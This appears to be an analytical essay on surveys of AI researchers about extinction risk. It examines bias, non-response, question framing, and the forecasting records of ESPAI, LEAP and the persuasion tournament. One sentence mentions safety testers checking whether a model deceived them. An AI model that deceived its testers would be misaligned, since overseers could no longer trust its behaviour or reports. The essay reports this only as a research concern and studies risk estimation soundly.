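Critics often dismiss warnings from AI companies as advertising, arguing that a product that might take over the world must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. Conitzer thinks some scepticism is healthy, since some of these companies are likely to go public soon at extremely high valuations. But he doubts that any company would choose to market a product by stressing how much damage it could do, and his impression is that many of the employees who raise the alarm are entirely sincere.

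They are probably sincere, but sincere people can still be biased. A person can honestly believe that AI will soon transform the world partly because their job, friends and savings depend on it. This bias mainly inflates estimates of how capable AI will become. The same interests can lower estimates of how dangerous it will be, because warnings may frighten customers and attract regulation. An employee who thinks the company's product might kill everyone also has to explain to themselves why they still work there, which is easier if they settle on a low probability.

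The safety field also has interests, and they can affect the surveys as well as the people who answer them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers who had supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Some researchers suggested that this funding may have influenced how ESPAI worded its questions about extinction. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers are concerned about existential risk. That is a good reason to ask about the risk, but it does not show that the wording was neutral.

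In the February 2026 survey, respondents could name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15% chose technical safety research. More chose advocacy and policy. This is some evidence that specialists are not simply promoting their own work, although attendees who work on policy may have been promoting theirs.

Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. Conitzer mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon gave up a job to say so, which an employee repeating the company's own warnings does not have to do. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who puts the risk at 2%, as at least one of Bensinger's respondents did, deserves particular attention. Such cases are too few to produce an estimate, and people who resign are a selected group,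 but self-interest, the most obvious bias to suspect, cannot explain what they say.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie introduced the "certainty trough" in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. He argued that uncertainty about a technology depends on a person's distance from the work. People who produce the knowledge about it are quite uncertain, because they know how the tests were done and what could be wrong with them. People who are committed to the technology but rely on others' results are the least uncertain, and they form the trough. Uncertainty rises again among people who are hostile to the institutions behind the technology or prefer a rival one.

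The missiles are a good comparison because nobody had ever fired one in a nuclear war, so engineers had to infer from test flights how accurate a missile would be on a route it had never flown. Similarly, safety researchers have to infer from tests of existing models how a much more capable system would behave once people could no longer correct it.

If the pattern holds for AI, people who test models for dangerous behaviour should be the least sure that AI is safe. Researchers who build or use models without studying their failures should be more confident, and outside critics less confident. The surveys fit the first prediction, because specialists gave the higher probability, 25% against 5%, which expresses more doubt about humanity's safety. The last prediction fits less well, because O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the public assess the risks of AI in similar ways.

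The interviews by Field and colleagues fit MacKenzie's pattern only if one separates the question of whether AI research can be automated from the question of whether people can control the result. The laboratory staff were closest to the work and seemed more confident than the academics on the first question, which is the reverse of what the pattern predicts for people who produce the knowledge. Many insiders are openly uncertain on the second, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show. A laboratory researcher may be committed to the technology on the first question and produce the evidence on the second, so MacKenzie's categories do not sort people neatly.

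That flexibility is a weakness, since a critic can move a group into or out of the trough to suit almost any result. The selection effect also predicts that specialists will be more worried than other researchers. A fairer test would compare staff at one company who test models for dangerous behaviour, staff who make them more capable and staff who sell them. All three groups would need access to the same unreleased models. The test would also have to measure how worried each person was before taking the job, because worried people may choose to become testers.

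## Whether the answers represent the field and express settled views

People choose whether to answer a survey, and this can distort the results. Before a talk by Soares at Harvard, Kestin and Soares asked the audience a slightly altered version of ESPAI's main extinction question. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ESPAI's respondents. The format and the date also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. ESPAI's organisers tried much harder to reach people with no special interest in the subject, but 85% of the researchers they contacted did not respond.

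Even a perfect sample would not solve a second problem, which is that respondents may have had no settled view to report.

### Non-response bias

Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. For an average or a percentage, its size is

error = share who did not answer × (result among those who answered − result among those who did not).

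In ESPAI's 2023 round, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If only 28% of the invited researchers who did not reply would have done so, the survey overstated the share by 8.5 percentage points, which is the 10-point difference multiplied by the 0.85 of invited researchers who did not reply. If both groups hold the same views, the error is zero however few people reply. Having more respondents does not reduce the error if the same kinds of people stay away.

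Nobody knows how the researchers who did not respond would have answered, but one can calculate how much a given difference in willingness to respond would affect the results. The table shows the effect if researchers who would give the stated probability or more were more likely to respond than the rest.

| How many times likelier they were to respond | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 5% |
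|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 32% |

The 5% median is therefore fairly sensitive to who responded. If researchers who would answer 5% or more were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as their colleagues, the field's true median would be below 5%. But even a factor of three would leave a sixth of the field giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

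### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, received an invitation in 2023, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist, which some researchers doubt. He thought people could use almost any answer to such a question to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and would rather fund research that does.

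If many researchers who share Dietterich's view also declined, the survey is missing sceptics. His complaint about the assumption is weaker because it does not apply to the three questions about extinction, and the answers to those were, if anything, higher.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not take part either, because she generally ignores strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects that the people who reply are more junior, or keen to make themselves heard. She also pointed out that the organisers had left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics. People who publish only there received no invitation, so a higher response rate would not have added their views.

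Other critics worry about the organisers' links to the AI safety community. The invitations gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could have guessed what the survey would cover. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a possible bias in the opposite direction, because expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

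### What AI Impacts's replies settle

In October 2025, AI Impacts published Grace's replies to its critics. On the response rate, she cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and a predicted rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A rate of 15% is respectable by that standard, but surveys with typical response rates can still be badly biased.

Her reply to the suspicion that unconcerned people quit partway through is better. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. This rules out any large effect from people quitting, but only for 2023. Grace and colleagues report that just 73% finished the 2022 round, which produced the figure on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that 48% put the chance at 10% or more. If the 179 respondents who skipped that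 question had all put the chance below 10%, the figure would have been 36%.

Grace also argues that the extinction questions could not have kept most people away, since the invitation did not mention risk. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 left because they thought the chance of an extremely bad outcome was below 5%, including them would reduce the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49% and bring the median just under 5%. This worst case is far-fetched, so the real effect must be much smaller.

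The organisers' affiliations do not seem to have affected response rates much either. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and each combination got an initial response rate of 8% to 9%. She admits this was not a careful experiment.

To check for demographic bias, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Mitchell was therefore right that established researchers reply less often, but this apparently had little effect on the results, since senior and junior respondents gave similar probabilities of an extremely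 bad outcome. Women thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. People who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so including more of them would have raised the overall estimate. The shortage of industry researchers is more worrying, because laboratory staff and academics disagree about how fast AI will advance. But according to AI Impacts, the median estimate among industry respondents was also at least 5%.

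These checks can only detect differences in publicly available information, such as age, country and citation count. They can't detect whether researchers who find the whole subject silly were more likely to ignore the survey. AI Impacts's best argument is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, but this doesn't show what sceptics who didn't respond would have said.

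In 2024 the organisers provided a link where people who declined to take part could explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands who declined used it. Two wanted to avoid helping campaigns to slow AI down or drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace thinks such motives could account for perhaps 10% of non-respondents, and probably fewer. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, 53% of the field would still give at least 5%. If sceptics made up 20% of non-respondents, the share would fall to 48%. Twelve replies are far too few to determine which case is closer to the truth.

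The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is another reason for caution. Its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was only 2%, although it drew on authors from the same two conferences as ESPAI's early rounds, offered the same five outcomes and had a slightly higher response rate (20%).

Paying respondents more might show whether people who respond hold different views from those who don't. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 results, calculated that the organisers had spent about $138,000 on paying respondents. The commenter suggested instead inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each $100, which would cost the same if about 35% took part. The larger payment should attract people who have no interest in the future of AI but would like $100. Grace also lists paying some respondents much more than $50 as a way to measure the remaining bias.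 If the better-paid group had a much higher response rate but gave the same answers as the others, the question of bias would be largely settled.

So it is very unlikely that worried activists produced ESPAI's results by answering the survey in large numbers, but it is much less certain that the field's true median is 5% rather than 2% or 3%.

### Tasks, occupations and years

A framing effect occurs when changing a question's wording or format, but not its content, changes people's answers. A large framing effect suggests that respondents are making up their answers on the spot. Someone who knows her height, by contrast, will give matching figures in feet and in centimetres. ESPAI's organisers look for framing effects by giving different versions of a question to random groups of respondents.

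The 2023 round produced these estimates of how long it would take AI to reach human level:

| What respondents estimated | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (all answers) | 24 |
| The same, naming a year for each of three given probabilities | 17 |
| The same, naming a probability for each of three given years | 34 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 93 |

The respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who were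 asked about all occupations had also first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem less plausible to them than it would to someone thinking about tasks in the abstract.

The answers also depend on the format of the question. Half of the respondents read a probability, such as 50%, and said how many years it would take to reach it. The others read a number of years, such as 20, and gave the probability that the machines would exist by then. Anyone with a definite forecast in mind could use it to answer either question. But the second group's forecast date was twice as far away as the first group's, and the same format had produced later dates in both earlier rounds, so chance cannot explain the difference.

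Any single date reported from the survey also depends on analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that ESPAI's respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. The year 2047 is the result of this procedure, not a figure a typical respondent wrote down.

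Some answers also fit badly together. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a review of the 2023 results, the blogger Zvi objects that the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence. Such machines would already beat people at everything by definition, and Zvi thinks something built so differently from a person is unlikely to be only slightly better. A respondent could reply that "vastly" sets a high bar, but few people can have thought carefully about what the word meant.

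The answers about catastrophe have a similar problem. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, they gave "extremely bad" an average of 9%. About half of the same people later estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and their average was 16.2%. These answers are consistent only if respondents thought catastrophe was more likely without such machines than with them, or did not consider permanent disempowerment extremely bad. A more likely explanation is that the first average was lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of them neutral or good.

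Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen or what the AI would be able to do. When a question leaves so much open, each respondent has to fill in the details, and small cues in the wording can influence what they assume.

### One in fifteen million

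In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a far larger effect among college graduates asked to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

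The second group's question differed from the first's in both format and examples, and either could have influenced the answers. A blank followed by a percentage sign suggests a whole number between 0 and 100, while a list of rare accidents suggests a similarly low probability. Neither version is neutral, so the experiment does not show that the lower figure is the true opinion.

AI Impacts doubts that this undermines ESPAI. If respondents meant 0.0001% but felt they should enter a whole number, they would have written 0 or 1, not 5. Many wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of them meant tiny numbers. To Grace's knowledge, the effect has appeared only once. She would also expect people who think more about AI risk to come across other examples of rare events and lower their estimates, but ESPAI respondents who had thought more about it gave similar or slightly higher figures.

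This is a good reply to the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and wrote it down wrongly, but it does not address the more worrying possibility that they had no number in mind. In that case, the format supplied most of the answer. AI researchers use probabilities at work, so the format may sway them less than it swayed the graduates. The organisers could easily test this by giving "1 in X" and a few examples to a random half of their respondents.

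### The wording of three scenarios

The same institute faced criticism of its own wording in November 2025, when it published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys a group of experts about AI. The panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could make songs as good as a major label's and handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Critics complained that anyone who expected less progress had no option, and that calling this scenario "slow" made rapid change seem normal. A co-author of the report replied that panellists only had to consider which scenario would match best, and that some of them thought the slow one had already happened. AI progress during 2026 has weakened the complaint that the slow scenario was too ambitious, but it is still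 surprising that experts who read the same description disagreed about whether it had already happened.

The other complaint was about what the figures meant. The institute first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario after the end of 2030. Suppose a panellist is 60% sure of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects hardly any. She might write 100%, because that is the most likely vote, or 60%, because that is her probability, and a reader could not tell which she meant. The institute accepted the criticism. A comment on its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that events most closely match the rapid scenario. The respondents' answers stayed the same, but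 the institute had wrongly reported a predicted vote as a probability.

### Asking researchers what worries them

O'Donovan and colleagues avoided asking for probabilities in their University College London survey. They object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Karanam argues in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the value of researchers' views lies "not in their predictive power" but in showing how people close to the technology see its risks.

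The team listed people who had written papers that appeared in four AI categories of an online archive since 2020. In the summer of 2024 it emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk came to 3.4%.

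The 3% figure is low, but no worry reached 11%. It also depends on how the team drew its categories, because "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately. Together, the three would come to about 8% at most. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

AI Impacts criticises the survey for its 4% response rate, for reporting no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and for excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate as 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because 7.6% of those invited started the survey, 5.3% completed it, and 4.3% remained after the team removed people who had not ticked the consent box. The fairest comparison is between completion rates, which were 5% for this survey and 14% for ESPAI. Respondents were not paid, so those who replied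 were probably people who care about AI's place in society, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely. ESPAI has the better sample, but its questions are not necessarily better.

The two surveys would be compatible even if nobody had named extinction as their greatest worry. Suppose that every AI researcher gives extinction a 5% chance and is nearly certain that AI will spread a great deal of false information during elections. All of them could name misinformation as their greatest worry, and the median probability of extinction would still be 5%. People also tend to worry about things that are already happening or that they could do something about. The same pattern appeared in ESPAI, where 86% of respondents said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The subtitle of Karanam's article, which says that the survey suggests researchers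 are not concerned about the existential threat, therefore does not follow from the survey's results.

Still, a 5% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of about 400 million lives. We might expect someone who believed that figure to give extinction priority over misinformation. Respondents may have a milder outcome in mind, or care less about distant events. Or 5% may be a number they give when asked, rather than a belief that affects what they worry about or work on.

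O'Donovan and colleagues also do not apply their criticism of ESPAI consistently. They call the 3% a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks, but it can correct that focus only if researchers do have some special insight into the future.

### What an unstable answer is still evidence of

Answers that depend on a question's wording can still show a change over time if the wording stays the same. In 2022, with both question formats combined, ESPAI's respondents put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 37 years away. A year later, even the format that produces later dates gave 34 years. Grace and colleagues invited authors from more venues in 2023, but those from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample. Researchers had therefore come to expect such machines sooner, even if none of the dates is very reliable.

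Unstable answers can also show that researchers have no settled view. If AI researchers had established that catastrophe was impossible, they would have answered 0% to every version of the question. At least 64% of ESPAI's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome some probability above zero. This is evidence against the claim that the field has examined the danger and dismissed it, but it is not evidence that the field has established the risk to be 5%. A government cannot learn from the survey whether the risk is one in twenty or one in a million.

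ESPAI cannot show how firmly any individual holds a view, because each respondent sees only one version of a question. The organisers could ask a few hundred people both versions, a month apart, then show each person their two answers and let them explain or revise what they said. If most people settled on a figure and gave it again when asked later, their final figures would be better evidence of their opinions than their first answers.

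## Whether expertise improves forecasts about AI

A researcher who consistently gives the same figure for the risk may still be wrong, so the survey argument also needs premise 5, that AI researchers' judgement tracks the truth on questions of this kind. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but researchers have also predicted when AI would manage dozens of specific tasks, and some of those predictions can now be graded.

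### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting the errors of confident professionals, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed danger in a burning building and nurses who spotted infections in premature babies before any blood test came back. Despite these opposite starting points, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for things the expert can observe to reliably predict what will happen, and if the expert has had long practice with prompt feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but professional stock pickers do not. In either case, how confident experts feel is a poor guide to whether they are right.

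Kahneman and Klein added that a professional can have real skill at some parts of a job and none at others. AI researchers are a good example. A researcher who predicts from the first hour of a training run that it will fail learns within days whether the prediction was right, and makes hundreds of such predictions in a career. But nobody has had any practice at predicting how machines far more capable than people would affect the world. If Steinhardt is right that AI systems change in kind as they grow, the patterns researchers have learned may also stop holding. Safety specialists work closer to the subject, and can sometimes check whether a model they suspected of deceiving its testers was doing so, but they have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else.

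These conditions apply to intuition, not to calculation. An astronomer who has never seen an asteroid hit the Earth can calculate whether one will, because the theory of gravity is so accurate. A forecast of AI catastrophe could be sound in the same way if a well-tested theory supported it. But ESPAI's respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey, so most of them must have relied on intuition.

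### Specialists and generalists

For about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 people whose job was to comment or advise on politics and economics. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that specialists were barely better at forecasting events in their own area than well-informed people from other areas. Many would have done better by assuming that current trends would continue. Forecasters who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds beat those who explained everything with one big theory, and the most famous experts tended to be less accurate than obscure ones.

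Politics is harder to predict than the score of next year's language model, so Tetlock's results may not apply to technical forecasts about AI. They do apply to forecasts of how governments and companies will behave once they have very powerful AI, because his experts answered that kind of question badly.

Tetlock later helped to run a team in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies, which is where the word "superforecaster" comes from. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses it for people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of that tournament, or who did very well on a public forecasting site. Superforecasters kept their lead in later years, so luck cannot explain it. Forecasting is therefore a skill that non-specialists can have, at least on questions answered within a year or so.

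### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody has shown skill at forecasting extinction from AI. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they describe two ways to justify a probability to someone who doesn't already share it. A car insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. The arrival of superhuman AI has no comparable past cases, and no theory predicts its result. That leaves personal judgement, and they see no reason for a government to base restrictions on it.

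A good record in tournaments would not help much, they argue, because ordinary scoring barely punishes mistakes about rare events. Tournaments often use the Brier score, the average of

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% worsens their expected score by only 0.009², or about 0.00008. They could exaggerate every small risk tenfold and still win the tournament.

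The usual reply is that policy rests on guesses anyway. Grace makes this argument for her surveys, and it is right as far as it goes, because a government that does nothing about AI is also betting on a probability. How precise the guess has to be depends on the policy. Suppose that a measure would remove a hundredth of whatever risk there is, and that a government values eight billion lives at $1 million each, or $8 quadrillion in total. The measure is worth its price if

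probability of extinction × 0.01 × $8 quadrillion > cost.

If it costs $10 billion, it is worth buying whenever the probability is above 1 in 8,000, so someone who puts the probability at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 5% can agree to buy it. If it costs $1 trillion, the probability has to be above 1.25%, and they disagree.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the "hundredth" is also a guess, and that some measures might increase the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they repeat their objection to the probabilities and recommend policies that make society more resilient, since these are useful whether the risk is large or tiny. That is sensible advice for choosing among cheap measures, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to pay for an expensive one. The government still has to make that decision, with or without a stated probability.

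### ESPAI's milestones after three years

In October 2023, ESPAI asked respondents when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible once a laboratory with ample money and computing power could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to. Grace and colleagues collected around 250 estimates for each task. The table compares ten of their combined forecasts with the state of AI in December 2026. "By" marks forecasts for which they published only a latest year.

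| Task | Year for a 50% chance | Done by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune an open language model | By 2028 | Yes |
| Build a website that takes payments securely | By 2028 | Yes |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | By 2033 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | By 2033 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | By 2033 | Not clearly |
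| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 | Very probably |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | No |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper fit for a leading conference | 2042 | Very probably |
| Routinely think up and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Partly |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Yes |

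Some of these happened well before 2026. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, AI systems found and patched previously unknown flaws in open-source software without human help. That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its system had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper; the best human score was 90. Also in 2025, a leading conference on language technology accepted a paper produced almost entirely by an AI system called Zochi, with human help on the figures and formatting.

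The last row, on the Millennium Prize problems, is the most striking. These are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026, three years after ESPAI's respondents put such an achievement 27 years away. The milestone requires the machine to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and a strict judge could ask how much help it had. But respondents who expected to wait until 2050 were not imagining a machine that would need only a little help in 2026.

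Each of the ten forecasts gave a 50% chance by a date after 2026, so well under half of the events should have happened by now. At least five have, and probably seven. One early event would not show that a forecast was wrong, but this many early events is evidence of error across the group. The choice of tasks exaggerates that error somewhat, because half of the ten involve mathematics or AI research, where progress has been especially fast. The successes are also not independent, because a single improvement in machine reasoning made several of them possible. Results on the two physical tasks don't suggest that respondents were too cautious about robots.

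Earlier rounds had a better record at first. Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 forecasts for AI Impacts and judged that respondents had expected nine of the narrow tasks to be done by early 2023, when ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times further away (0.26) or nearer by the same factor (0.29), so their timing was about right on average. But 0.21 is not much better than the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% to every question.

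A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, an online version of the same analysis, thought the 2016 group had just been lucky. In 2022, respondents predicted that several milestones were about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. They made the same prediction for at least one milestone that AI had clearly reached before the survey began. Their dates had also moved in the wrong direction since 2016. Grace and colleagues report that, of 18 tasks that appeared in both 2016 and the later rounds, respondents moved 15 further into the future.

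### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

ESPAI shows how accurately AI researchers forecast, but not whether anyone else would have done better. Testing that requires experts and outsiders to answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 experts and outsiders for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, and tried to persuade each other.

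According to Grace and colleagues' summary, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk said 2%, and specialists in existential risk generally said 4.75%. The groups were small, and the AI experts' median could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5% to 10%. The superforecasters were also less worried about risks in general. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that they gave human extinction from any cause a 1% chance by 2100, while the experts gave it 6%. The groups may therefore disagree about AI mainly because they differ in how readily they expect disasters of any kind.

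By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute graded the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of these questions were about AI. Three concerned language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

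| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four outcomes were independent, one could multiply the ratios between the columns, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They were not independent, because the same rapid progress in language models produced them all. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. (A year later the Olympiad was no longer a test of anything: *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got full marks.)

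The experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters because they were more optimistic about technology, rather than better informed. They expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, but on the climate questions this made their forecasts less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts of the price of clean hydrogen were also further off.

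Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, so knowledge or forecasting skill helped. But the typical member of either group did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had also failed to beat rules of this kind.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk and found that all the correlations were close to zero. This is a weak test, because 38 questions over three years can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well, and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, the results don't support the claim that the best forecasters think the danger is small, or that the people who anticipated AI progress think it is large.

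### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better long-term test than ESPAI, despite the trouble its confusing question about "rapid" progress caused in 2025. LEAP asks the same people questions every month, and many of their forecasts can be checked within a few years. Tetlock and Narayanan are among the co-authors of its first paper, so Narayanan, a leading critic of extinction probabilities, does not object to forecasts that can be checked.

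Murphy and colleagues chose 339 experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. The panel includes highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, prominent economists and policy specialists at non-profit organisations. It covers more parts of the extinction question than ESPAI's selection rule does, and panellists spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write out their reasons. But prominence is an odd criterion if the aim is accuracy, given Tetlock's findings on famous experts. The panel is a good guide to what advisers would tell a minister, but that may not be the best forecast available.

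The experts gave similar forecasts whether they were computer scientists, economists, company staff or policy specialists. Superforecasters mostly agreed with them but expected slightly less progress, and the public expected noticeably less. Perhaps all the informed groups read the same news and reason about it similarly. If so, following AI closely improves a forecast, but a career in machine learning adds little.

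In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a quarter gave less than 30%. AI did so about a year later. Their forecasts were closer than those of ESPAI's respondents, who answered two years earlier and faced a stricter question, but few of the 2025 experts can have expected it so soon.

The 2026 surveys included a question about task length. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and measures the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.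 On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and covered more than four fifths of the rise that the experts expected over eight months.

All three groups underestimated the speed, and the experts' median was only 24 minutes above the public's. The groups differed more on when AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a working day, though possibly less than 80% of the time.

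Panellists learn from feedback. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, and superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs about twice as much. They can only learn this way on questions that produce feedback.

### What errors about progress imply about safety

AI researchers have mostly been late, and it is tempting to conclude that they must also have underestimated the danger. LEAP's own numbers seem to support this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. A panellist who considered only those two possibilities, and gave rapid progress a 20% chance,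 would put the risk at

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If she then learned that progress would certainly be rapid, she would have to raise it to 10%.

That reasoning is valid only if the 2% and the 10% are right, and a late forecast isn't evidence of whether they are. Someone who was wrong about how fast AI would improve may also have been wrong about what fast-improving AI would be like, and so have estimated the risk as too low or too high. Suppose a researcher feared a machine that would pursue a badly stated goal with no grasp of what people meant. The systems that arrived early are good at working out what people mean, so she might reasonably lower her estimate. She might also lower it if she had underestimated how much AI could help with safety research. But faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which was the reason LEAP's panellists gave for expecting more danger.

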